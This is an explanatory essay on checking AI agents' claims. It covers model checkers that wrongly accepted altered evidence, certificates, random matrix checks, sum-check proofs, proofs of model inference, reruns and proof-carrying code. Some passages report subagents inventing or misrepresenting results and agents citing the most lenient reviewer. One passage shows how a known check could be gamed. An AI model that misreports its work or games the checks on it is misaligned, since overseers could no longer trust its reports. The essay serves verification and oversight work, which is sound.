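Many models can get the same question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. Instead, all 37 picked the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others. The answer key may be mistaken on some of these questions, and the models right. If the key is correct, comparing the models' answers would not have exposed the error on the question where all 37 agreed.

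These are extreme cases, and both studies used models that are now old. Lu and colleagues found that a checker from another model family helps on average. But to find out how much a second model adds, the retailer would have to count how often it catches errors the first one missed.

### An experiment with altered evidence

A rule-based checker is ordinary software that tests for conditions someone has written down. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, September 2026) compares a rule-based checker with two model checkers. In the paper's system, agents change the settings of network routers. Trusted software then queries the routers and compiles the results into a file of evidence. The system declares the job complete only if the file shows that the change worked.

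The researchers took six files that did show this and made four altered versions of each. One contained an outdated snapshot of the network. Another attributed some output to a command that was not on the approved list. The third included a later observation that contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring tool's summary as raw router output. All 24 altered files were correctly formatted and passed the system's existing checks, although each defect was visible in the text.

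Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, then judged all 30 files three times each, in random order and without knowing which ones the researchers had altered. Both models accepted the six clean files, and they accepted all 24 altered files every time. The rule-based checker accepted the clean files and rejected all the altered ones.

The rule-based checker got a perfect score, but the researchers had written its rules for the four kinds of defect it was tested on. They say it recognises only those four and is not a general solution. The score shows that code can catch such defects once someone has thought of them, but not how well the checker would do on other kinds.

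The models' result is more informative, though it comes from one small experiment. The 24 files were variations on six originals, and neither checker was a top model. The researchers also hid the rules from the models, which might have done better with a list of things to look for. But anyone who can write that list precisely can usually turn it into code, which costs less to run than a model and checks every item.

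The models' verdicts were perfectly consistent, which is easily mistaken for reliability. Asking the question three times to be safe would have produced the same wrong answer each time. A checker that accepts every file, right or wrong, has an *a*/*f* of 1, so its approval does not change the odds that a file is right.

Another of the group's experiments used 27 files in which the evidence came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record or predated a fault. A check of the contents alone accepted all 27. Ordinary software checks of source and date rejected all 27, and adding a model to them changed none of the decisions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of their model checker "remains unproven". They keep it as an extra check that can block a completion but can't override a failed rule.

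### What model checkers can add

Someone has to foresee a kind of error before writing a rule for it, and many claims can't be checked by an exact rule. No short program can decide whether a rounding fault is a good explanation for the overcharges, or whether a research paper answers its question. The alternative to having a model check such claims is often to spend a person's time on them or leave them unchecked.

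There are signs that models can do this work. In the research experiment, the lead agent had instructions to double-check what its subagents reported. The researchers later went through the logs and found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The lead agent had caught all five, and none reached the final papers. This is better than what Smyth and colleagues describe, where agents relayed their subagents' claims. But five cases is a small sample, and it would not include a misreport that fooled both the lead agent and the researchers.

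The same project also had AI reviewers assess drafts of the papers. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the human experts rejected both papers too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same record. A checker's record shows how reliable it is only if it has checked both right and wrong work. In the altered-evidence experiment, the two models would have looked perfect if they had been tested only on the clean files.

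The content of the reviews is better evidence than their verdicts. The reviews included many of the human experts' main objections, for example that an agent had concluded no method could work after trying six of its own. But they gave serious and trivial faults similar weight, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, so an agent that can choose among checkers may give the most weight to the most lenient one.

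Model checkers also do better when they gather evidence instead of giving an impression. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system built to do this. One model reads the task, but not the agent's account of its work, and lists the conditions a correct result must meet. Another looks for gaps in the list. Others then propose a test for each condition, run it on the files the agent delivered and review the outcome. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict. No model can award a pass, and a test that fails to run counts as "not verified".

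The researchers tested the system on recorded runs of command-line tasks, with five runs per task. On 36 tasks, some runs had succeeded and others had failed, so the choice of run mattered. The system ranked a successful run first on 30 of these. A checker that used the same underlying model but only scored the written record did so on 24. Of the checker's scores, 77% fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided its choice.

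The comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage. The system earned credit whenever a successful run was among those tied for first place, and sorting runs into a few broad categories produces more ties than giving them fine-grained scores. The best published result for score-only checking, with a different model, is also about 28 out of 36. Gathering evidence probably helps, but by fewer than six tasks.

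Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the system while it worked. The agent then solved 11 of 12 research-level mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. The extra effort may explain part of the gain. Runs took about ten times as long, and on the mathematics and command-line tasks the system sent the agent back to work if it tried to stop too early.

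One case shows how a model can help find errors that a benchmark misses. An agent had written a fast program for a standard matrix calculation, finding the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and the program had received full marks on the benchmark. The checking system tried it on 4,083 matrices and found a two-by-two matrix on which it failed. Two of the entries were around 10²³ in size and the other two were less than 1. Rounding wiped out a small difference between two huge numbers, so the program returned an eigenvector that did not satisfy the condition in the task. The benchmark's correctness tests had used only matrices with entries of ordinary size.

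The model suggested testing that matrix, but anyone can run the program on it and see the program fail, so accepting the finding doesn't require trusting the model.

The system's mistakes on six tasks show where it still depends on judgement. In two, it approved a failed run after testing it against material the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read one sentence of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the tests that would have settled the matter.

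### Which checker can do which job

An agent's check of its own work is best seen as part of the work. The check is useful, and reasoning models mostly do it unasked, but an agent's closing statement that it has double-checked the total gives little extra reason to trust the total.

A second model, preferably from a different family and with access to the files as well as the report, is most useful for raising objections. An objection can be specific enough to test, such as an order missing from the list or an input that breaks the script, while an approval usually leaves nothing to test. Objections do need testing, because at the rates in the table, about four in ten of GPT-5's objections would be to correct claims. The second model's approval may be enough when little is at stake, and it can also help to decide when a check that takes more work is worthwhile.

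If someone can state a condition exactly, a program should test it, and a model's approval should not override a failed test. If the code is correct, the program's false acceptance rate for that condition is close to zero, and no model in these studies comes near that rate. A person still has to decide whether the condition is the right one to test.

In the refund example, the programmer's code therefore has to check the total, the list of affected orders and the claim that there are no others. A second model's agreement with $48,317.20 would add very little. The model could be more useful for reviewing the refund rule before anyone writes code, to find ambiguities such as which day's price counts as "advertised". It could also search for overcharged orders that involve no rounding. The programmer could confirm such an order in a minute, and even one would show that the agent's explanation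 was wrong or at least incomplete.

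## Results that are cheaper to check than to produce

To check the refund total, the programmer's code has to repeat the whole calculation. Many other results take far less work to check than to produce. An agent could spend hours finding such a result by a method nobody understands, and a short program could still confirm it in seconds. So it helps to ask both how likely a claim is to be wrong and whether it has a sound check that takes less work than the original.

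Factoring is the standard example. Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 attempts, from 2 to 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication still takes well under a second, while finding the factors can take many machines weeks.

The gap is smaller for sorting. Sorting a million orders by value takes about 20 million comparisons, and checking that each value is at least as large as the one before takes about a million. But a list with half of the orders missing can also pass that check, so the checker has to confirm that the sorted list contains the same orders as the original. This is easy if the agent also supplies each order's position in the original list. The checker can then confirm that the lists are the same length, compare each order with the entry at its original position, and reject any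 position that appears twice.

### Answers that come with a certificate

The list of positions is a certificate, meaning extra data that makes a result quick to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys programs that give a certificate with every answer. A fault in LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn helped develop, partly motivated the work. One LEDA program tested whether a graph (a set of points with links between some of them) is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. An early version wrongly answered "no" for some planar graphs and gave users nothing they could use to check the answer.

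A certifying version of the program returns a layout without crossings if the graph is planar. If it isn't, the program returns a part of the graph that makes such a layout impossible. By Kuratowski's theorem, every non-planar graph contains at least one of two patterns (one is five points that all connect to each other), and no planar graph contains either. A faulty program that answered "no" for a planar graph could not have produced a valid certificate, so the user would have noticed the fault.

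A simpler graph problem shows how short a certificate can be. A manager wants to split 40 staff into two shifts so that nobody works with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the certificate is the two lists of names, and the checker goes through the quarrels once to confirm that no quarrelling pair is on the same list. If it is impossible, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cal have all quarrelled with one another, two of them must share a shift wherever the manager puts the other 37. Checking those three quarrels rules out all of the more than 500 billion ways to split the staff. Such a ring exists in every impossible case, so a correct program can always supply one.

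Certificates can also show that no better answer exists. For example, the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462 is 21. Checking that 21 divides both is easy, and the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21 certifies that nothing larger does. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so it can't be larger than 21.

A certificate shows that one answer is right, whatever produced it, but the program may still be wrong on other inputs. A wrong answer can get through only if the checker is also faulty, and the checker is usually short enough to read closely.

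In the refund example, claim (d) is that these 1,212 orders are affected. A certificate for this claim would list the price charged and the advertised price for each order. The checker would look up both prices in the retailer's systems and apply the refund rule. If the retailer took 600,000 orders that year, the checker would examine about one in 500. The certificate would not help check claim (e), that no other orders are affected.

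### A random check of matrix multiplication

Some results are quick to check without any certificate. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up most of the work of running a language model. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test of whether a matrix C is really the product of A and B:

1. Pick a random list of 0s and 1s, *r*, with one entry for each column of C.
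2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(B*r*).
3. Multiply C by *r* and compare. If the two results differ, C is wrong.

To multiply a matrix by a list, multiply the entries of each row by the corresponding entries of the list and add them up. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an agent reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of *r*:

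| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test finds it whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which is half the time. The test catches any wrong matrix, of any size, at least half the time. For any wrong entry of C, the possible choices of *r* form pairs that differ only in the position for that entry's column. Switching between the two choices in a pair changes the gap between A(B*r*) and C*r*, in the wrong entry's row, by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero for both, so at least one of them exposes the error.

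A wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and *k* rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. After twenty rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong C is below one in a million, while a correct C always passes if the arithmetic is exact. By Bayes' rule, passing all twenty rounds multiplies the odds that C is right by more than a million. Repeating the test helps because each round uses fresh random numbers, whereas a model that rechecks the same work may repeat its mistake.

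Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes *n*³ steps, or a billion, where each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. One round of the test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, at about *n*² steps each, or three million in all. Twenty rounds take 60 million steps, about a seventeenth of the work of the full multiplication. Picking the entries of *r* from a million possible values instead of two reduces the work further. At most one of those values can hide a given error, so one round of three million steps gives about the same assurance as twenty rounds with two values.

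The agent must not have *r* before it commits to an answer. If it were told that the checker would use (1, 1), it could report the rows (19, 22) and (44, 49). Both entries in the bottom row are wrong, but they still add up to 93, so the answer would pass the test.

Until recently, nobody had ruled out a method of multiplying matrices almost as fast as this check. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing down their entries, or roughly *n*² steps. In November 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the exponent is 9/4, so the number of steps has to grow roughly as *n* to the power 2.25. The check will therefore always take fewer steps than the multiplication for large enough matrices. Exponents leave out constant factors, so they don't determine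 which method is faster at a given size. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out the faster multiplication method, but for a matrix with 1,000 rows it is still fairer to compare the check with the ordinary method.

The theorem is easier to check than it was to find. Mathematicians had worked on the question for more than fifty years. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. For *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt its 592 modules and ran them through two separately written checkers, which both accepted the proof.

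### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test works only for matrix products. Verifiable computation is the study of methods for checking almost any calculation. A prover does the calculation and then convinces a verifier that the result is right, while the verifier does much less work. Many of these methods rely on the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a verifier check a very long sum without adding it up.

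Take the formula g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy. When x and y are each either 0 or 1, there are four cases, with values 0, 1, 2 and 6. The prover says that they add up to 9, and the two parties proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up the cases for y only, which leaves a formula in x, and sends it: 7x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, and calculates 7 × 5 + 1 = 36. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
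3. The prover sends a formula for g(5, y): 16y + 10. The verifier checks its values at y = 0 and y = 1: 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, and calculates 16 × 3 + 10 = 58. It then works out g(5, 3) directly from the original formula, gets 58 as well, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover says the total is 10. The true formula, 7x + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these cross at x = 0, so unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false claim. At x = 5, it has to claim 41 when the true value is 36. It can send another false formula, such as 21y + 10, which passes the next check because 10 + 31 = 41. But at y = 3 that formula gives 73, and the verifier's own calculation gives 58.

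A false total passes the check only if one of the verifier's random numbers falls on a crossing point. If the verifier picks each number from 101 possible values, the chance of this is at most 2 in 101. Real systems use a much larger range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) picks from about 2¹²⁴ values.

With four cases, the verifier could have added them up itself. With 30 variables there are over a billion cases, but the verifier checks only 30 short formulas and computes one value of g. The prover still has to compute the whole sum and must also produce the formulas.

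To prove that a program ran correctly, the prover writes every intermediate value in a table. The program's rules become equations that the entries must satisfy, and the prover uses sum-check to show that a randomly weighted total of all the violations is zero. The last step of sum-check requires some information about the table, which is far too big to send. The prover therefore publishes a commitment beforehand, a short fingerprint that fixes every entry, and later reveals a few values that the verifier can check against it.

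The prover can avoid a live exchange with the verifier by calculating the "random" numbers itself from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which makes them impractical to steer. The result is a single file that anyone can check later. Such a proof is called succinct if it is much smaller and quicker to check than the calculation, and zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the data. Removing the live exchange makes the proof's soundness depend on assumptions, such as that nobody can break the hash function. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing Sable's interactive version at about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

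### What it costs to prove a model's output

Proofs of this kind can show that a particular language model produced a particular reply. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) considered such proofs infeasible at the scale of language models. In January 2026, *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues) still called them impractical for the largest models. They have since become much more practical, but they require a lot of computation.

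The table compares an earlier system, zkLLM, with Sable. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | What it proved | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 18.8 s |
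| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40.2 s |

Sable is much faster for the size of the model, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. But its proofs are hundreds of times larger, and they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters, so for now Sable suits models whose parameters are already public.

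Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, does keep the parameters secret. Solberg reports that on one GPU it took 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 prompts for a model with 400 billion parameters, or about nine seconds each, with proofs of 18.8 MB. But by default each proof covers only one token of the reply, while a Sable proof covers the entire reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times inference. Sable's is 41 to 50 times on Qwen2.5.

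At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is affordable for one important reply. For an agent that makes 200 calls of this size, the proofs would cost $12.80 and take about five hours on one GPU.

Both systems also require changes to the model. Solberg's proofs apply to a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary inference rounds in ways that vary from run to run. In a test on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The loss is small, but the proof covers what customers receive only if the provider serves them this version.

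*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by proving ordinary inference and limiting the rounding error allowed in each operation. In tests on five models, the limits rejected none of about 3.8 million honest calculations. The guarantee is slightly weaker than an exact match, because limits that allow honest rounding also allow equally small dishonest changes.

Other methods need much less computation because they check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along a path through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the proof is about 1.7 MB. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks the layers that matter most to the output and adds less than 1% to the provider's running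 time. The commitment makes it practically impossible to alter the values afterwards. Whether the check detects values that were wrong from the start depends on which parts it examines, so the guarantee is statistical.

### Running the computation again

An alternative to a proof is to run the computation again and compare the results. This is easy for the retailer's script, but with a language model an honest rerun may still give a different result. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers approximately, in a format called floating point, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

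GPUs add numbers in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together. A different order can change the total, usually by a tiny amount. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too. The retailer can avoid such differences in its totals by storing money as whole cents, since whole numbers within the computer's range add up to the same total in any order.

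One solution for language models is to hold constant everything that affects rounding. Alves and colleagues specify the GPU type, the software versions and the order of additions, so that an honest rerun matches byte for byte. Chong and colleagues also require identical hardware and software. They found that a checker can rerun part of a reply by having the model continue from the prompt and the beginning of the reply. Regenerating the last 50 tokens of a 792-token reply took 2.6 seconds, compared with 32.1 seconds to generate the whole reply.

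A partial rerun saves less work than it seems to, because it checks only the part that it regenerates. Chong and colleagues propose having several checkers pick random segments. Suppose someone has altered 2 of 20 segments, and ten checkers each pick 2. By their formula, the checkers will find an alteration 88.5% of the time. But together the checkers regenerate as much text as a complete rerun, which would find an alteration every time. The scheme mainly helps when many checkers can each do only a little work.

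Another solution is to allow for small differences. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores a summary of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a checker compares this with its own calculation. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. Checking is also much faster than the original inference, because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can process a finished reply all at once. In Solberg's measurements of an ordinary serving program, reading a 4,096-token prompt took 0.46 seconds, while generating 15 more tokens took about 0.6 seconds. The checker needs a copy of the model, so customers of companies that keep their models secret can't use this method.

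### Rerunning only when someone objects

Rerunning every result is wasteful if most are right. In a dispute scheme, everyone accepts a result unless somebody challenges it within a set time. Alves and colleagues describe one that their company runs. The model's operator puts up a deposit and publishes an encrypted record of each request and reply. If someone challenges a reply, a committee reruns the request on protected hardware and compares the replies byte by byte. The operator keeps the deposit if at least two-thirds of the committee reproduce the reply, and otherwise loses some or all of it. As long as challenges are rare, the scheme takes little more computation than ordinary inference.

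When two sides disagree about a computation that is too long for a judge to repeat, they can narrow down the disagreement by comparing their intermediate results at the halfway point. If these match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the part that contains the error until they reach a single step, which the judge then carries out. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons.

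These schemes require little work only because they leave the checking to someone else. One honest checker is enough to expose a false result, but that person needs a reason to look, a way to rerun the work and enough time before the deadline. Irreversible actions should wait until the deadline has passed. If the retailer used such a scheme for its refunds, it would have to hold the payment file for a few days and make sure somebody rechecked it in that time, because a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to object.

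### Proving who wrote a claim and proving the claim

The methods for language models in the last three sections establish that a certain model produced a certain reply, not that the reply is true. If the agent misreads the refund rule and reports the wrong total, a proof of inference will confirm that the model wrote that total. In a dispute scheme, the rerun will produce the same wrong total, so the challenge will fail. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reduce hallucination, which is when a model produces plausible falsehoods.

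Knowing which model wrote something is still useful. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. After such a switch, the error rates the retailer had measured for its agent or for a model checker would also be out of date.

For claim (c), the retailer would want a proof about the script instead of the model. The proof would show that a stated program, run on data with a stated fingerprint, produces $48,317.20, so no one would need to trust the agent on that point. But it would establish no more than rerunning the script on the same files, so it would not reveal a mistake in the script or a gap in the data.

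### When to recompute instead

Recomputing the refund total is better than proving it. The retailer has the data, and a program can go through 600,000 orders in seconds. Producing a proof would take longer, and checking it would require software that is much harder to understand than the refund rule. The programmer can also write a new program instead of rerunning the agent's script, and doing so may reveal errors that a proof would leave in place.

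Whether a proof saves compute overall depends partly on how many people want to check the result. Let *P* be the compute needed to produce a proof, *v* the compute needed to check it and *w* the compute needed to rerun the work. If *m* people each want to check, a proof saves compute only if *P* + *mv* < *mw*. For Sable's 4,096-token example, producing the proof takes 92.5 seconds of GPU time and rerunning the model takes 1.86 seconds. Even if checking the proof took no compute, about 50 people would have to check the result before the proof saved any GPU time. An auditor who already has the model loaded on a suitable GPU can rerun the work in a tenth of the time that Solberg's verifier takes to check the proof on one processor core. The rerun also reproduces the result exactly, because this version of the model uses only whole numbers.

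Proofs make more sense when the checker can't rerun the work because the model's parameters are secret, the checker has no GPU, or the data is private. For example, the retailer's bank might want evidence for the refund total before it releases the money, but the retailer doesn't want to share its customers' orders. A zero-knowledge proof could show the bank that the rule gives this total without revealing any order. The bank would still need a reason to believe that the fingerprint belongs to the real order data, such as an auditor's signature.

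### Claims that have no cheap check

For some claims, no check is cheaper than the original work, and for others a program can't do the checking at all.

Claims of absence are hard to check because a single counterexample could be anywhere. Mathematics sometimes provides a shortcut, as with the quarrelling staff, and an index can do the same for data. If a complete, sorted list of order numbers goes straight from 50,112 to 50,114, order 50,113 does not exist. Claim (e) has no such shortcut unless someone has already sorted the orders by how much the customer was overcharged. Otherwise the programmer has to go through every order, which a program can do in seconds. A succinct proof could show someone without access to the data that the rule picks out exactly 1,212 of the orders on a list, but not that the list is complete. Claims of absence are even harder to check when there is no list to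 search. If an agent reports that its script has no security flaws, tests can find some flaws but can't rule out others, although code can sometimes come with a proof that it has a particular safety property.

Checking a claim about causes usually requires an experiment. For claim (f), running last year's orders through a corrected copy of the billing system might take minutes, but building a faithful copy could take days. The result may also be less clear than the claim. If 1,100 of the overcharges disappear and 112 remain, rounding explains most of them, but the rest have some other cause.

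If the agent forecasts that refunds will stay below $10,000 next quarter, the retailer can check the arithmetic and the past figures now, but it won't know whether the forecast was right until the quarter ends. If the agent instead gives this an 80% chance, even the outcome won't show whether 80% was the right probability, because such a forecast should fail one time in five. The retailer would need dozens of similar forecasts to tell whether the agent's probabilities are reliable, and it may have to decide how much money to set aside long before then.

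Quality is hard to check because people can rarely state it as an exact condition. A program can confirm that an email apologising to customers contains the right refund and is under 200 words, but not that it is tactful. Adding more measurable conditions may help, but an agent can meet all of them and still write a bad email. A person has to read it, perhaps after a model has pointed out the worst sentences. Reading one email that goes to everyone takes a couple of minutes, but reading 1,212 individual ones would take days.

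## Requiring the agent to supply a proof

An agent that writes a program may also claim that the program is safe to run. This is a claim of absence, so tests alone can't establish it. An expert can take a long time to work out from finished code why a program is safe. The receiver can avoid this work by refusing to run any program that arrives without a proof that it is safe.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee showed that requiring a proof was practical for small programs. They called the technique proof-carrying code. Their programs ran inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where one bad instruction can crash the whole computer.

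### How proof-carrying code works

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It states which parts of memory the code may read and write, and what the receiver guarantees when it starts the code.
2. A program called a condition generator goes through the code and produces a logical condition. If the condition is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the condition and sends it with the code.
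4. The receiver runs the condition generator on the code it received. A small checker then confirms that the proof establishes this condition and that every step follows from the published rules of logic. If so, the receiver runs the code.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps two numbers for each user's process, a tag and a data value. The policy lets the user's code read both, but change the data value only if the tag is not zero. A seven-instruction program adds 1 to the data value if the tag is not zero. The condition for this program is that it may read both numbers and, if the tag is not zero, may change the data value. This follows from the policy in a few steps, and the checker confirmed the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

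Suppose the programmer had left out the instruction that skips the change when the tag is zero. The condition would then require permission to change the data value in every case. The policy doesn't give that permission, so no valid proof would exist.

The receiver doesn't need to trust the producer, who may be careless or malicious. If someone alters the code on the way, the receiver will usually derive a different condition from it, and the proof will no longer match. If the altered code still passes the check, it also obeys the policy. A digital signature doesn't give this assurance, because it shows only who supplied the code, and people can sign unsafe programs too.

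### The packet filters

Necula and Lee's main test used packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network messages an application should see. Their policy let a filter read the message and a small scratch area of memory, but write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps so a filter could not run forever. Finally, it protected certain registers (the processor's storage slots) that the kernel relies on.

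They wrote four filters by hand in the processor's own instructions.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code, proof and supporting data | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

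The proofs were typically about three times the size of the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the software needed no help, thousands of times longer than checking it.

The kernel checks a filter once and can then run it at full speed. Kernels at the time usually interpreted each filter and checked every memory access, which made filters about ten times slower. Compared with that method, the TCP filter saved enough time to make up for the initial check after about 1,200 packets, or little more than a second on the university network where the researchers recorded their test data. Compared with a faster method that inserts safety checks into the code, the filter needed 28,000 packets, or about half a minute, to make up for the initial check.

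The filters were favourable cases because they had no loops. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction program with a loop that computes a checksum. To prove anything about a loop, the producer normally needs an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. Their software couldn't find one, so they wrote one by hand. The checker still needed only 3.6 milliseconds.

### What the receiver still has to trust

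The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. For proof-carrying code, it includes the following:

| Part | What a mistake in it can do |
|---|---|
| Safety policy | Permit something harmful |
| Condition generator | Produce the wrong condition, so that the proof is about something else |
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | Make a false statement provable |
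| Proof checker | Accept an invalid proof |
| Description of the processor | Rule out behaviour that the real chip can show |

The checker was the easiest part to trust, because Necula and Lee's was only about five pages long. Condition generators were harder to trust because they have to handle every kind of instruction. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) reports that a commercial generator had 23,000 lines, and considers a machine-checked proof of its correctness a daunting task.

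Appel proposed doing without the generator. Instead, a logical description defines what each processor instruction does, and defines no next step for a forbidden one. A program is safe if it can always take another step. The producer has to prove this from basic logic and arithmetic, and also has to prove every principle that earlier systems had built in.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, reduced the trusted computing base to 2,668 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system. They mention that early web browsers able to run Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the larger trusted base would have about twelve security bugs and the smaller one about one. The estimate is rough because the code is very different, but it shows why they wanted a trusted base short enough for a person to read.

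Only 803 of those lines were the checker program. The other 1,865 specified what it was supposed to check, and most of them described the processor. These lines need as much scrutiny as the program. One bad rule among them could let a producer prove anything. If the definition of safety is badly worded, a valid proof could be about something irrelevant.

The smaller base meant more work for the people producing proofs. Princeton University's project page, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, gives 2010 as the date of the paper that combined all the pieces, nine years after Appel's proposal.

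### Who should do the work

In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) points out that finding a proof may require laborious analysis or a person's help, but the producer only has to do it once. Each receiver then does one quick check, however many times it runs the code. The producer is also in the best position to know why the code should be safe.

This suggests a more general rule that whoever wants others to act on a claim should do the work of making it checkable. If the evidence is missing, the receiver can refuse to act without showing that the claim is false.

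In the refund example, the agent should therefore supply the payment file and the certificate for claim (d), which lists both prices for every order. If the agent can't say which price it used for an order, the retailer should hold that payment.

Applying the rule to an agent saves less money than it does between strangers, because the retailer pays for the agent's work as well as the check. It is still usually worthwhile, because an hour of extra work by an agent tends to cost less than an hour of a programmer's time, and the programmer can reuse the checking code next quarter.

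### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the published policy. The policy for the packet filters placed no condition on a filter's answer, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed. A policy can include conditions on the result, but then somebody has to state exactly what the result should be, and the proof is likely to be harder.

For the retailer, a simple policy might let the refund script read only the order files and price list, and write only to the payment file. A proof that the script follows this policy would protect the retailer's other data, but it would give no reason to believe the $48,317.20 figure, because a script that deducts every discount twice could also follow the policy.

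Safe code can also lack a proof. No method can automatically find a proof for every safe program, and a proof can in principle be far longer than the code. The producer can sometimes make safety easier to prove by adding a check that runs with the program, such as one that stops it if a position is beyond the end of a list. The check makes the program a little slower.

### Checking an agent's actions before they happen

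*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents. The model can only propose an action, such as deleting a file. A small program first checks the action's preconditions, for example that the file is in a permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old. If they hold, the program carries out the action and checks a postcondition, which states what should be true afterwards. The conditions are written in Lean, the proof language that OpenAI used for its matrix multiplication theorem. The model doesn't have to find a proof, because software can evaluate each condition directly.

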